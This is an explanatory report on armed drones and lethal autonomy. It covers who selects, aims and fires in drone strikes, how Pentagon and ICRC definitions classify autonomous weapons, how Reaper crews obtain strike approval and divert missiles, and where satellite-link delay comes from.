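# Armed drones and lethal autonomy: human target selection, machine aiming and firing, and the delay of satellite control

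## The steps of a drone attack and who can perform them

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. The United States first fired missiles from one in combat in 2001. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Lethal autonomy is a narrower term for a machine's ability, once a person has switched it on, to select and strike targets without further human approval.

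Someone is usually making the decisions in a drone attack, though people often assume otherwise because the cockpit is empty. According to the same CSIS paper, three to six people are involved when a single small drone hits a single target, including a pilot, an operator who monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision to strike. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of the attack a person performs and which parts software performs than to start by asking whether a drone "is autonomous."

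Military planners call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". *Of Course the Pentagon Is Pursuing Autonomous Killer Robots* (2019) gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The table splits the attack into nine steps instead, because "target" here covers both choosing what to attack and getting permission to attack it.

| Step | What a person does | What software can do |
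|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Steers, or sets a route before launch | Follows the route and corrects for wind and drift |
| Search | Watches the video and moves the camera | Scans the picture and flags possible targets |
| Identify | Judges what the object is and whether it is military | Assigns the object to a target class, such as armoured vehicles |
| Select | Decides to attack this particular object | Picks an object that fits a stored description |
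| Authorise | Permits the use of force, under the law and the rules of engagement | Proceeds on a permission that someone gave before launch |
| Aim | Keeps the crosshairs or laser on the target | Tracks the target across the picture as it moves |
| Fire | Releases the weapon or commits the drone to its dive | Times the release |
| Guide to impact | Steers until the end | Homes in on the target (terminal guidance) |
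| Break off | Aborts if, say, a civilian appears | Aborts on preset conditions, such as leaving a permitted area |

Software can take some part in every step, but it does some of this work much better than the rest. For example, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reported that the range of onboard recognition had increased from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. The study credits the software with seeing through camouflage that fools the eye, but elsewhere lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the things it still struggles with. Both may well be true of different software in different conditions, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for how well a machine "identifies" targets.

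### Three kinds of armed drone

Large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper with its wingspan of about 20 metres, carry missiles or bombs and return to base afterwards. A crew in a ground station, which may be on another continent, flies the aircraft and decides when to release a weapon. The crew uses a satellite link once the aircraft is far away. More people share the steps of this kind of attack than of any other kind of drone attack.

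First-person-view (FPV) drones are small and cheap. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and generally flies it straight into the target. Ukrainian firms made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to CSIS's Ukraine study, and the same airframe can also serve as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. Commands travel by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it. Russia introduced the cable version in 2024, and Ukraine soon copied it to get around jamming, according to International Policy Digest. Most FPV drones drop or drift off course if the link is cut. This weakness creates much of the pressure to hand steps over to software, but the handover was still small in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of a national output of nearly 2 million drones of all types.

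Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones are the third kind. A loitering munition flies over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. A one-way attack drone, such as the Shahed type that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities, typically flies to a point that someone chose before launch. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*.

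Human involvement varies most in this third kind. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, compares two examples. With early versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. Both are called loitering munitions, so readers can infer very little from that term about who picks the target.

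### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The two definitions of autonomous weapons that dominate the debate come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to the paper, once a person has activated the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings (heat, shape, movement, sound or a radio signal) match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. In a March 2026 restatement, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the user therefore "cannot determine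 in advance who or what will be struck", nor exactly when or where.

The American text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is very close on the central point. An autonomous weapon system is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the missing adjective, but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so nothing much hangs on it. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.)

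The directive also defines two categories that the ICRC does not use. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed so that a person can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks, such as a column on a road, counts as such a group. Loading "tanks" or a model of tank into the software does not count as selecting a group, because it only names a class of target.

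Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may automate almost every step of an attack except selecting the target, which a person must do. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, time the shot and home in on the selected target. The ICRC likewise does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates by itself or "locks on" to a target that someone has already defined.

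The ICRC and Pentagon definitions differ on borderline weapons. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons because the victim's own weight or movement sets them off, while the Pentagon's directive excludes mines from its scope. The Pentagon classes homing munitions that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in such a way that the selected target is probably the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. This classification depends on the crew's tactics and a judgement of likelihood, since the munition itself will go for whatever matches. One could fairly argue that some of these munitions are autonomous under the ICRC's wording.

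### Why selection is the test

Neither definition mentions whether a pilot is aboard, since that doesn't determine whether a person or a machine chooses the target. A Reaper has no one in it, yet a person chooses what it hits. A crewed warship may carry a close-in gun that, in automatic mode, selects and shoots down incoming missiles without a sailor's command, which makes the gun an autonomous weapon under either definition. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise excludes drones as such, "fire-and-forget" bombs, and loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to attack a target a person picked beforehand.

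Whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence doesn't determine whether it is autonomous either. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon may be technically simple and need not use any AI. An FPV drone can use a neural network to recognise vehicles and track one through the last seconds of flight, yet still be semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the vehicle.

The test has a soft spot, and it is the verb. The Future of Life Institute quotes the researcher Heather Roff asking, of an older version of the Pentagon's definition, whether "select" means "detect" or "select". The 2023 glossary calls target selection the "identification" of a target for engagement, which doesn't quite dispose of her question, since identification is also the ordinary word for what recognition software does. The useful distinction is between sorting and deciding. Software that draws a box around a truck and labels it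 "truck" has sorted it. Target selection is the decision to attack that truck. (The ICRC would add that the decision to launch the weapon, and so to carry out the attack, always remains a human one in law, however loosely people talk of machines deciding.)

A more serious worry is that software outside the weapon may be starting to select targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones can select targets in the directive's sense, and that the definition should therefore cover this software as well as the drone. The ICRC deliberately treats "decision support systems" as a separate subject. The CSIS argument has merit, because if a program ranks the targets and a tired officer accepts the top one every time, the officer's selection may be only a formality. But an officer who can refuse a target, and sometimes does, has control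 over the strike that an officer who hears about it afterwards lacks, and a definition should distinguish the two.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses other terms, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* gives their usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the system can apply force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without authorisation while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

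The match is only rough, and the labels have no legal standing of their own. The directive's glossary contains none of them. For both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not expressly refer to autonomous weapons in general. It puts duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, wherever in the loop a manufacturer places them. A person in the loop who approves a strike on a school bus therefore breaks the law, while using a fully automatic gun to shoot down a missile over open sea may be entirely lawful.

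The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision once the drone has found a possible target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon, but its users operate it as a semi-autonomous one. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's categories on similar grounds, because many existing weapons fit more than one of them depending on the mode they are in.

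### One vehicle, three arrangements

Each example below involves a loitering munition with a camera, recognition software and terminal guidance, and an armoured vehicle standing beside a road. Only the orders and the settings differ.

In the first arrangement, the operator sees the vehicle on the screen, judges it to be hostile, gets a commander's permission and marks it. The software then steers the drone in. In the second, the operator sends the drone to a stretch of road with permission to attack armoured vehicles there for the next half hour. The software finds one, shows it on the screen and begins the attack unless the operator stops it. The third works the same way as the second, but with no one watching.

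| Step | Person marks the vehicle | Person supervises | No one after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and identify | Person, with software helping | Software | Software |
| Select | Person | Software | Software |
| Authorise | Person, for this vehicle | Person, for a class, area and time | Person, for a class, area and time |
| Aim, fire, guide to impact | Software, once the person commits | Software | Software |
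| Break off | Person, while the link lasts | Person, while the link lasts | Software, on preset conditions |
| Loop label | In | On | Out |
| Pentagon category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| ICRC definition | Not an autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |

From the roadside, the final dive could look identical whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the permission covers only that vehicle. With a human on the loop, the software selects the target and the permission covers any vehicle that fits the description. Taking the human out of the loop removes only the power to break off the attack. The move from "in" to "on" is the bigger change, and under both definitions it is what makes a weapon autonomous. Supervision still matters a good deal, and the ICRC observes that almost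 all autonomous weapons in use today are supervised by a human operator who can intervene. Its value in a particular attack depends on how many seconds the operator has and whether the link is working.

Suppose the link fails in the first arrangement just after the operator marks the vehicle, and the drone carries on and hits it. Nobody could have called the drone back, and in everyday speech the human was out of the loop by then, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous because a person chose that vehicle. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, which is a valid selection of a specific group. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether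 the commander's selection still covers them, and the 2023 directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be.

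## How a crew carries out a strike by satellite

In an attack by an MQ-9 Reaper, people select the target, and usually several of them have to agree. They may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft and work through a satellite link, while an autopilot, a camera turret and the missile's own guidance system do much of the flying, aiming and steering.

A strike in July 2016 is unusually well described because an outsider watched it. Peter Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, sat directly behind a sensor operator who was guiding a Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle. *The Distance Paradox* reports on Lee's research among the two Reaper squadrons of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). By the time a Reaper crew reaches that point in a strike, a different crew has already flown the aircraft and many people have discussed the target.

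### Two crews for one aircraft

Air forces split a Reaper flight between two crews, an arrangement they call "remote split operations". A small crew near the airfield launches the aircraft over a line-of-sight link. Manual take-offs and landings need this direct link because satellite control is delayed, according to Munguia's *SLR*, an article from the American wing that flies many of the Reapers. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* says the local crew then switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal, climbs, and hands control to a second crew in the United States. The second crew flies the mission and hands the aircraft back for landing. In 2008 the local crew also calibrated the lasers before the handover, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper*.

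The second crew controls the aircraft through a cable and a satellite. According to Campo, an Air Force officer who has flown the Reaper and the older Predator, the cable runs several thousand miles from the cockpit to a satellite antenna. The signal then goes up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. With this link, a Reaper's range from its launch base depends only on the satellite's coverage and the aircraft's endurance, which Campo puts at 12 to 20 hours.

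Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists the official reasons for the split: fewer people deployed abroad, simpler supply, and control of many flights from one location. The split also lets crews change shifts while the aircraft stays over the same place, which is hard to do in a fighter jet.

Two people operate the aircraft. The pilot flies it, talks to the forces the mission supports, and releases weapons. The sensor operator, in the next seat, controls the cameras and the laser. By Campo's count, they have fourteen screens on average and nearly ten ways of communicating, including telephones, radios and text chat. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, tells them about weather, terrain and threats, and deals with the unit they are supporting.

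Imagery analysts at other sites watch the same video. Clausen writes that they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun in zoomed-in images. This is the Air Force's description of its own analysts and doesn't measure how often they are wrong. Even a sharp picture of a vehicle doesn't necessarily show who is inside it or nearby. One British intelligence coordinator told Lee about his first strike, on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives. The strike killed several civilians, and the crew watched for hours afterwards as people removed the bodies.

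### From sighting to permission

The route to permission depends on how much notice there is. Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, a 2017 account for the US Air Force, distinguishes deliberate strikes from dynamic ones. In a deliberate strike, someone has nominated the target in advance, and an air operations centre has checked its validity, the legal requirements, the choice of weapon and the likely harm to civilians before the crew attacks. In a dynamic strike, the target turns up during the mission. Most strikes by Thompson's wing were dynamic, and the conversation ran roughly as follows:

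1. The crew finds what it believes is a valid target. The pilot tells the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs air attacks on behalf of the ground force.
2. The controller takes the matter to the ground force commander.
3. The commander consults a targeting specialist, who estimates the harm to civilians and property, and a military lawyer, who advises on the law of armed conflict.
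4. If the commander is satisfied, he or she asks for approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command.
5. Once approval comes back down, the controller gives the pilot an attack plan in a standard format called a "nine-line". The pilot briefs the sensor operator on exactly how they will deliver the weapon.
6. The controller confirms the target and clears the crew to attack. The crew runs through its checklists, and the pilot fires.

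These six steps can take a few minutes or several hours. Commanders set the required rank of the approving officer for each campaign rather than for each type of aircraft. Thompson also points out that crews of conventional fighters and bombers follow the same procedure, so none of the steps exists because the drone's cockpit is on the ground.

On paper, British crews have worked to a stricter standard than American ones. AINonline (2014) reported that RAF rules forbade firing unless there was "zero expectation of civilian casualties", and required crews to presume that any person or place was civilian without clear evidence to the contrary. In Thompson's account, the American procedure is to judge whether the expected harm is acceptable. RAF crews had to follow the British rule even when flying American Reapers. American officers could therefore approve a strike that British officers could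 not, even with the same aircraft and software.

The evidence suggests that these approvals are more than a formality. Lee found that a crew might fire only once for every five or six times that the pilot began to seek authorisation or was called in for a potential strike. Forces News reported that the RAF fleet flew more than 155,000 hours and launched more than 1,500 weapons over a decade, or about one weapon per hundred hours. UK Defence Journal (2025) reported the Ministry of Defence's account of a strike in north-western Syria on 10 June 2025, in which the Reaper crew followed a man on a motorcycle and held fire until the area was clear of civilians.

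The number of people watching a strike can still give false comfort, because they are largely watching the same video from the same camera. Besides the crew, Lee lists the squadron's operations room, the air operations centre in Qatar and various intelligence agencies among those who may be watching live. If a wall hides a child from the camera, nobody watching that video can see the child, so extra viewers add much less protection than the same number of independent checks would.

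### What the machinery does

After people choose a target, machines do most of the repetitive work. An autopilot holds the aircraft's height, speed and course so the pilot does not have to make constant small corrections. The pilot must still choose an orbit that keeps the target in view and, before an attack, move the aircraft into position to fire.

The camera turret does the fine pointing. Nobody could hold a long lens steady by hand on a person several kilometres below a moving aircraft, so gyroscopes in the turret cancel out the aircraft's motion. An image tracker then follows the target. In principle it works like this:

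- The sensor operator marks a spot or an object in the picture.
- The tracker stores the pattern of light and dark around that mark.
- In each new video frame, it finds the closest match to the stored pattern.
- It turns the turret to bring the match back to the centre of the picture, many times a second.

This cycle runs on board the aircraft, without waiting for a signal to travel through the satellite. The tracker compares patterns but doesn't identify objects, so it would follow a hay cart as well as a gun truck. If the target goes behind a building or a similar-looking object crosses its path, the tracker may lose the target or switch to the wrong object, and the sensor operator has to correct the mistake.

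Pointing the camera also points the laser, because both sit in the same turret. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a laser designator alongside the aircraft's daylight and low-light cameras. The designator fires invisible pulses at the target, and some of the light scatters back into the sky. A seeker in the missile's nose measures the direction of the reflected light, and the fins steer the missile towards it. The pulses follow a pattern set in advance, so the seeker can tell this laser from any other nearby.

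A laser-guided Hellfire therefore stores no description of its target. It flies to the laser spot, whether that is on a tank or on empty ground. This makes it different from the weapons that worry the ICRC, which strike whatever matches a stored target profile.

The onboard tracking is also limited. Olson (2021), in *Automated Find Fix and Track with a Medium Altitude Long Endurance Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, lists as a limitation that such aircraft can lose track of a target after the command link is severed. A turret can keep pointing at a target only while it has a clear line of sight, and someone normally steers the aircraft to keep one.

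Olson built a prototype autopilot to do this. It estimated the shapes of buildings from successive camera images, worked out where the aircraft could fly without losing sight of the target, and generated turn commands. The prototype kept the target in view 100 percent of the time in flight tests and 96 percent in simulation, compared with 96 percent for a Reaper pilot and 82 percent for flying in a constant circle. However, the aircraft spent only 45 percent of the time in flight tests inside the area the software had calculated, so the 100 percent result seems partly due to luck. People still had to mark the target by hand, and Olson left automatic target identification to future work.

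### The missile's half-minute in the air

In the strike that Lee watched, the missile took about half a minute to arrive. The sensor operator held his breath throughout, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!" Lee writes in The Conversation that the Reaper was 20,000 feet, or about 6 kilometres, above its target. A missile fired from closer will arrive sooner.

If a missile takes 30 seconds to reach its target, a motorcycle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in that time. The crew selects the rider once, before launch, but the aiming has to continue until impact. The sensor operator watches the crosshairs and corrects the tracker if it drifts, while the pilot keeps the aircraft where the laser can reach the target. Either of them, or someone watching the video elsewhere, may notice something that the crew had not seen before firing.

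The crew can't call the missile back, but it can change where the missile lands by moving the laser spot. Thompson describes an established procedure for avoiding civilian casualties, in which the controller orders an abort and the sensor operator shifts the laser to an area where the explosion should harm nobody. Crews also move the laser on their own initiative. BBC's *How "shift cold" works* quotes the US Department of Defense on an attack against an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, Syria, on 9 September 2015. A motorcycle carrying civilians approached after the weapon had left the aircraft. The crew picked out an empty field nearby, and the weapon landed there.

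British crews have done the same. At a briefing that AINonline covered, an RAF squadron commander showed video of a Hellfire that a crew redirected into open ground because the targeted insurgent had moved into a neighbouring compound. Drone Wars UK, which keeps a list of British strikes, describes a very similar incident in April 2012, possibly the same one.

These are mostly military accounts of successful diversions, which armed forces have every reason to publicise. They show that diversion works, but not how often crews notice a civilian too late. To divert a missile, the crew needs an empty place within its reach, and that reach shrinks with every second of flight. The video is slightly old when it arrives, and the sensor operator's response takes time to travel back, so if somebody steps into view in the last second or two, it may be too late to divert the missile.

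Whether the crew can divert a weapon in flight also depends on its type. Reapers can carry bombs that steer by satellite navigation, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* notes that the aircraft's radar can supply target locations for them. A standard bomb of this type flies to coordinates the crew loaded before release. Moving the laser doesn't change its course, so the decision to release it is much closer to final than with a laser-guided weapon.

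At impact, the heat of the explosion blanks out the infrared picture for a few moments, and dust can hide the target for a minute or more. Campo writes that crews then typically stay to watch the results in clear detail, partly to assess the damage. They may also see people collect the dead and, sometimes, hold the funeral.

### Does the machine aim and fire?

On the Reaper, a human selects the target and fires the weapon, and the machine does most of the aiming. People often summarize drone warfare as if the machine also did the firing.

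The turret and its tracker can do most of the aiming, and the missile's seeker does the rest. Official accounts tend to credit the operator. Thompson, for example, describes the sensor operator "keeping the laser designator crosshairs precisely over the target". This is compatible with automatic tracking, because the operator chooses the aim point, supervises the tracker, takes over when it fails and remains responsible for the aim. But the operator does not steer the missile by hand all the way down.

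Firing is a separate human act. In Thompson's account, the pilot squeezes a trigger after the controller has given clearance. The RAF says on its website, as quoted in The Aviationist's *RAF Reaper Drone Footage Shows The Moment A Hellfire Missile Stops A Public Execution* (2017), that the Reaper isn't autonomous and cannot use a weapon without a command from its crew.

The person at the trigger can refuse to fire, and some have. Campo interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed in remote operations. About 4 percent of crew members had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those had tried to hide this from their superiors. Two of Lee's interviewees eventually could no longer kill even a positively identified enemy fighter in a lawful, authorised strike. One of them had been asked to choose between two men because a single missile couldn't hit both.

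Such refusals are rare, and crews' reasons for them don't always match what the law requires. An air force might regard them as a weakness, and a critic of autonomous weapons might regard them as the best argument for keeping a person at the trigger. A stronger argument comes from the more ordinary cases in the military accounts, where crews hold fire because a civilian has come into view.

The Reaper is therefore at most a semi-autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive, and it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. That classification would change if software chose the target, but not if the aircraft had a far better tracker or landed fully automatically.

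### Similar aircraft, and the practice in 2026

Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a smaller and cheaper armed drone that many countries have bought, divides the work in a similar way. A crew on the ground watches the video, chooses the target and releases a small guided bomb, which homes in on light from the drone's own laser. The basic model uses a line-of-sight link, so its crew must stay within a few hundred kilometres of the drone. A later version, the TB2S, adds satellite control. The TB2 also takes off and lands automatically, so it automates more of the flying than early Reapers did.

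By Campo's figures, the US Air Force's remote split operations grew from six Predator patrols in 2004 to 65 Predator and Reaper patrols in 2014. Each patrol kept roughly one aircraft in the air for most of a day. In November 2026 the trade site Unmanned Systems Technology reported that General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, had opened a facility in North Dakota from which crews fly Reaper missions for US Africa Command. Britain operates the Protector, the Reaper's successor, from RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire.

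Strikes controlled by satellite, however, are now a small share of all drone attacks. Air forces own dozens or hundreds of the aircraft used for them, while Ukrainian firms make millions of FPV drones. An FPV pilot is usually much closer to the target and doesn't need to call a general before each attack.

The split between local and distant crews is also beginning to disappear. Munguia describes a move towards automatic take-off and landing under satellite control, with the distant crew supervising and able to intervene, which would remove the need for a local flight crew. Most American Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft they flew. In a separate test, one pilot and one sensor operator from a special operations wing controlled three Reapers at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two people can't watch three video feeds as closely as they can watch one, so routine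 use of this method would probably shift more of the searching and tracking to software, even if the pilot still fired the weapons.

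## Where the delay in a satellite link comes from

The round-trip delay of a satellite link is the time between an event in front of the drone's camera and the aircraft acting on the operator's response, minus the operator's reaction time. Part of the delay is the time the signal takes to travel at the speed of light, which better electronics cannot shorten. The rest comes from the equipment that prepares, forwards and unpacks the signal.

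### From the camera to the screen and back

ABC News' *Inside the Drone War* described how video travelled from a drone over Afghanistan to the crew controlling it in California. The video went from the drone to a satellite, down to a classified site in Europe, and through fibre under the Atlantic to the crew's base. From there it went to other bases, the Pentagon and the ground commander in Afghanistan, who could be quite close to the aircraft and still receive its video by way of California.

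Each stage adds some delay:

1. **Camera.** Video is a series of still frames. At 30 frames a second, an event that just misses one frame waits about 0.03 seconds for the next.
2. **Compression.** Uncompressed high-definition video (1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 frames a second) amounts to about 660 million bits per second, or 660 megabits. The second-generation camera turret on these drones needs a link of only 3 to 10 megabits per second, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, an investigation of the American drone programme. An encoder would have to shrink high-definition video at least 65-fold to fit. It mostly does this by sending a complete picture now and then, and only the changes in between. Some methods also compare a frame with later ones, so the encoder has to hold it back until those exist.
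3. **Encryption and error protection.** Dedicated hardware encrypts the data quickly. Error protection can take longer, because the equipment often collects a whole block of data before adding the spare bits that let the receiver repair damage.
4. **Satellite.** The signal goes up to the satellite and down to a ground antenna.
5. **Ground network.** Fibre carries the data between continents, and each router on the way may hold it in a queue.
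6. **Decoding and display.** The ground station reverses the encryption and compression, then waits for the screen to redraw.
7. **Command.** The operator's response goes back through the fibre and the satellite. It is a tiny message that needs no video compression, but the aircraft's computer still has to receive it, decrypt it and move the camera or the control surfaces.

### The time that light needs

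The satellite usually accounts for the largest unavoidable part. A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 kilometres above the equator, at a speed that keeps it over one point on the ground. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres per second, so one trip up and down takes

2 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,800 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds.

*Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena* (Dougherty, Hill and Moore, 2002), a simulation study by US Air Force authors, gives the same minimum. The picture makes this trip once and the command makes it again, so the total is about 0.48 seconds. That figure assumes the satellite is directly overhead for both the aircraft and the ground antenna. If it is near the horizon for both, each leg grows to about 41,700 kilometres and the total to 0.56 seconds. The delay on real flights falls between these two totals.

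Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, about a third more slowly than in a vacuum. A fibre route of 9,000 kilometres, about the distance from Nevada to Germany, adds 0.045 seconds each way. CBS News put Creech Air Force Base in Nevada about 7,500 miles (12,000 kilometres) from the battlefields of Iraq and Afghanistan, and even a cable that long would add only 0.06 seconds each way.

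With 9,000 kilometres of fibre in each direction, the minimum round-trip delay over a geostationary link is between 0.57 and 0.65 seconds, excluding the time equipment takes to process the signal.

With a satellite in low Earth orbit, at a height of 550 kilometres, the picture and the command together spend only about 0.007 seconds travelling up and down. But a satellite that low covers only a small part of the Earth, so the data still has to cross the ocean by fibre or by laser from satellite to satellite. With the same fibre as before, the minimum delay is about 0.10 seconds, nearly all of it from the fibre.

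Processing matters much more on the low-orbit route. Suppose that compression, encryption, routing and display take 0.3 seconds in total. That would be about three quarters of the round-trip delay on the low-orbit route, compared with about a third on the geostationary route. A faster encoder is therefore probably the best improvement available for a low-orbit link, though it would help a geostationary link only modestly.

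A line-of-sight link does not pass through a satellite or cross an ocean. The crews who launch and land Predators and Reapers use one with a range of about 170 miles (270 kilometres), according to CorpWatch. A radio signal covers that distance and back in less than 0.002 seconds, so almost all the delay comes from processing.

### What officials and reporters have said

People often say that the delay in controlling a Predator or Reaper by satellite is one to two seconds. That is plausible, since it would leave roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for processing and queues after the signal's travel time. But published figures vary widely, and it is often unclear which part of the trip they cover.

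*Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation* (Thurling, 2000), an Air Force thesis, described delays of several hundred milliseconds as "not uncommon" when crews controlled Predators by satellite. At the time, nobody had tried to land one that way. SatNews (2009) reported that keeping take-off and landing crews near the front avoided a "2-second delay". Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded a Predator squadron, gave the highest of these figures. According to *A Division of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said a "six-second satellite delay" was the only reason crews in the United States did not fly whole missions.

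Other figures cover only one direction. ABC News gave 1.7 seconds for the picture to reach California. Fox News' *Drone pilots confront country's enemies from Nevada desert* gave 1.2 seconds for a command to reach the drone, attributing this only to "reports". Together, these make a round trip of 2.9 seconds, well above the usual claim. CorpWatch gave about a second for data to travel from the United States to a drone over Yemen, so the round trip would take about two seconds if the picture took as long to come back.

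The most careful account is *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2022 journal article by Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel. Thirtyacre puts the typical delay beyond line of sight at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction, a range taken from a 2005 report by the Dutch research organisation TNO. He counts the full loop as the sum of both directions, which gives 0.5 to 2.0 seconds. The 0.25-second figure is too low for a geostationary link between Nevada and the Middle East by way of Europe, because light alone needs about 0.29 seconds each way on that route.

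Babbitt's figure of six seconds is hard to reconcile with the rest. It would leave more than five seconds for processing, so either the video was waiting in long queues or he was including something besides the link.

None of these accounts reports a delay measured on a Predator or Reaper along with the points where timing started and stopped. Dougherty and colleagues complained in 2002 of "a lack of actual latency data" from drone operations and used assumed values. The popular figure of one to two seconds still appears to lack a public primary source. It is best treated as a reasonable estimate for geostationary links of that period, but a poor guide to any particular flight.

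### The move to lower orbits

On 22 December 2022, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, and the Air National Guard flew an MQ-9A in California with a command link through low-Earth-orbit satellites. The company said early testing showed that the link "significantly reduces latency" and could be used in all phases of flight (General Atomics, 2023). It was describing its own product and gave no delay figure.

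A few months later, the manager of the National Guard's test programme said a satellite upgrade would reduce transmission time "by a factor of 10" and more than double the bandwidth (quoted in Whatcott, 2023, *AATC Tests Enhanced Intelligence Gathering Capabilities with MQ-9 Reaper Upgrade*). The article does not name the orbit, but the upgrade is meant to allow "pole-to-pole operations". This suggests the satellites are not geostationary, since geostationary satellites are below the horizon at latitudes beyond about 81 degrees.

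A tenfold cut in delay is easy to believe for the satellite part of the route, where the path becomes about 65 times shorter. It is harder to achieve for the whole round trip, because with 9,000 kilometres of fibre each way, the minimum delay falls from 0.57 to 0.10 seconds, a factor of about six. A tenfold cut overall would also require much faster processing.

| Link | Minimum for picture and command, radio path only | Minimum with 9,000 km of fibre each way | Stated totals (none a documented measurement) |
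|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 270 km | Under 0.002 s | No ocean fibre needed | No figure in these accounts |
| Low orbit, 550 km | 0.007 s | 0.10 s | No total; General Atomics claims a significant cut and Whatcott reports a tenfold one |
| Geostationary, 35,786 km | 0.48 to 0.56 s | 0.57 to 0.65 s | 0.5 to 2.0 s in Thirtyacre; other accounts range from several hundred milliseconds to six seconds |

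The minimum delays for the two satellite links are for a low-orbit satellite that is overhead and a geostationary satellite anywhere from overhead to the horizon.

In a later trial, in April 2023, General Atomics flew its jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger drone in air combat manoeuvres with AI pilots over a low-orbit satellite link. SatNews' *GA-ASI flies MQ-20 Avenger autonomously using LEO SATCOM datalink* (2023) reports that engineers also used the link to retrain the AI pilots and send them back to the aircraft within minutes, during the flight. That June, Munoz (2023) reported in the defence publication Janes that the US Air Force had signed a 3.6-million-dollar deal to integrate a new satellite terminal into the Reaper.

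These are trials and development contracts, so they do not show how many Reapers, if any, fly routine missions over low-orbit links in 2026. Reaper crews have also begun to take off and land by satellite. *11th ATKS SLR Touch and Go* (Nuzzi, 2024) documents a crew practising touch-and-go landings this way in November 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that student crews now learn the method. This does not show which orbit they use, because computers aboard the aircraft make the quick corrections during automatic landing, so it can also work over a slow link.

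### Why more bandwidth does not shorten the path

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second, and delay is how long a given piece of data takes to arrive. Adding bandwidth does not reduce the delay caused by the distance the data has to travel.

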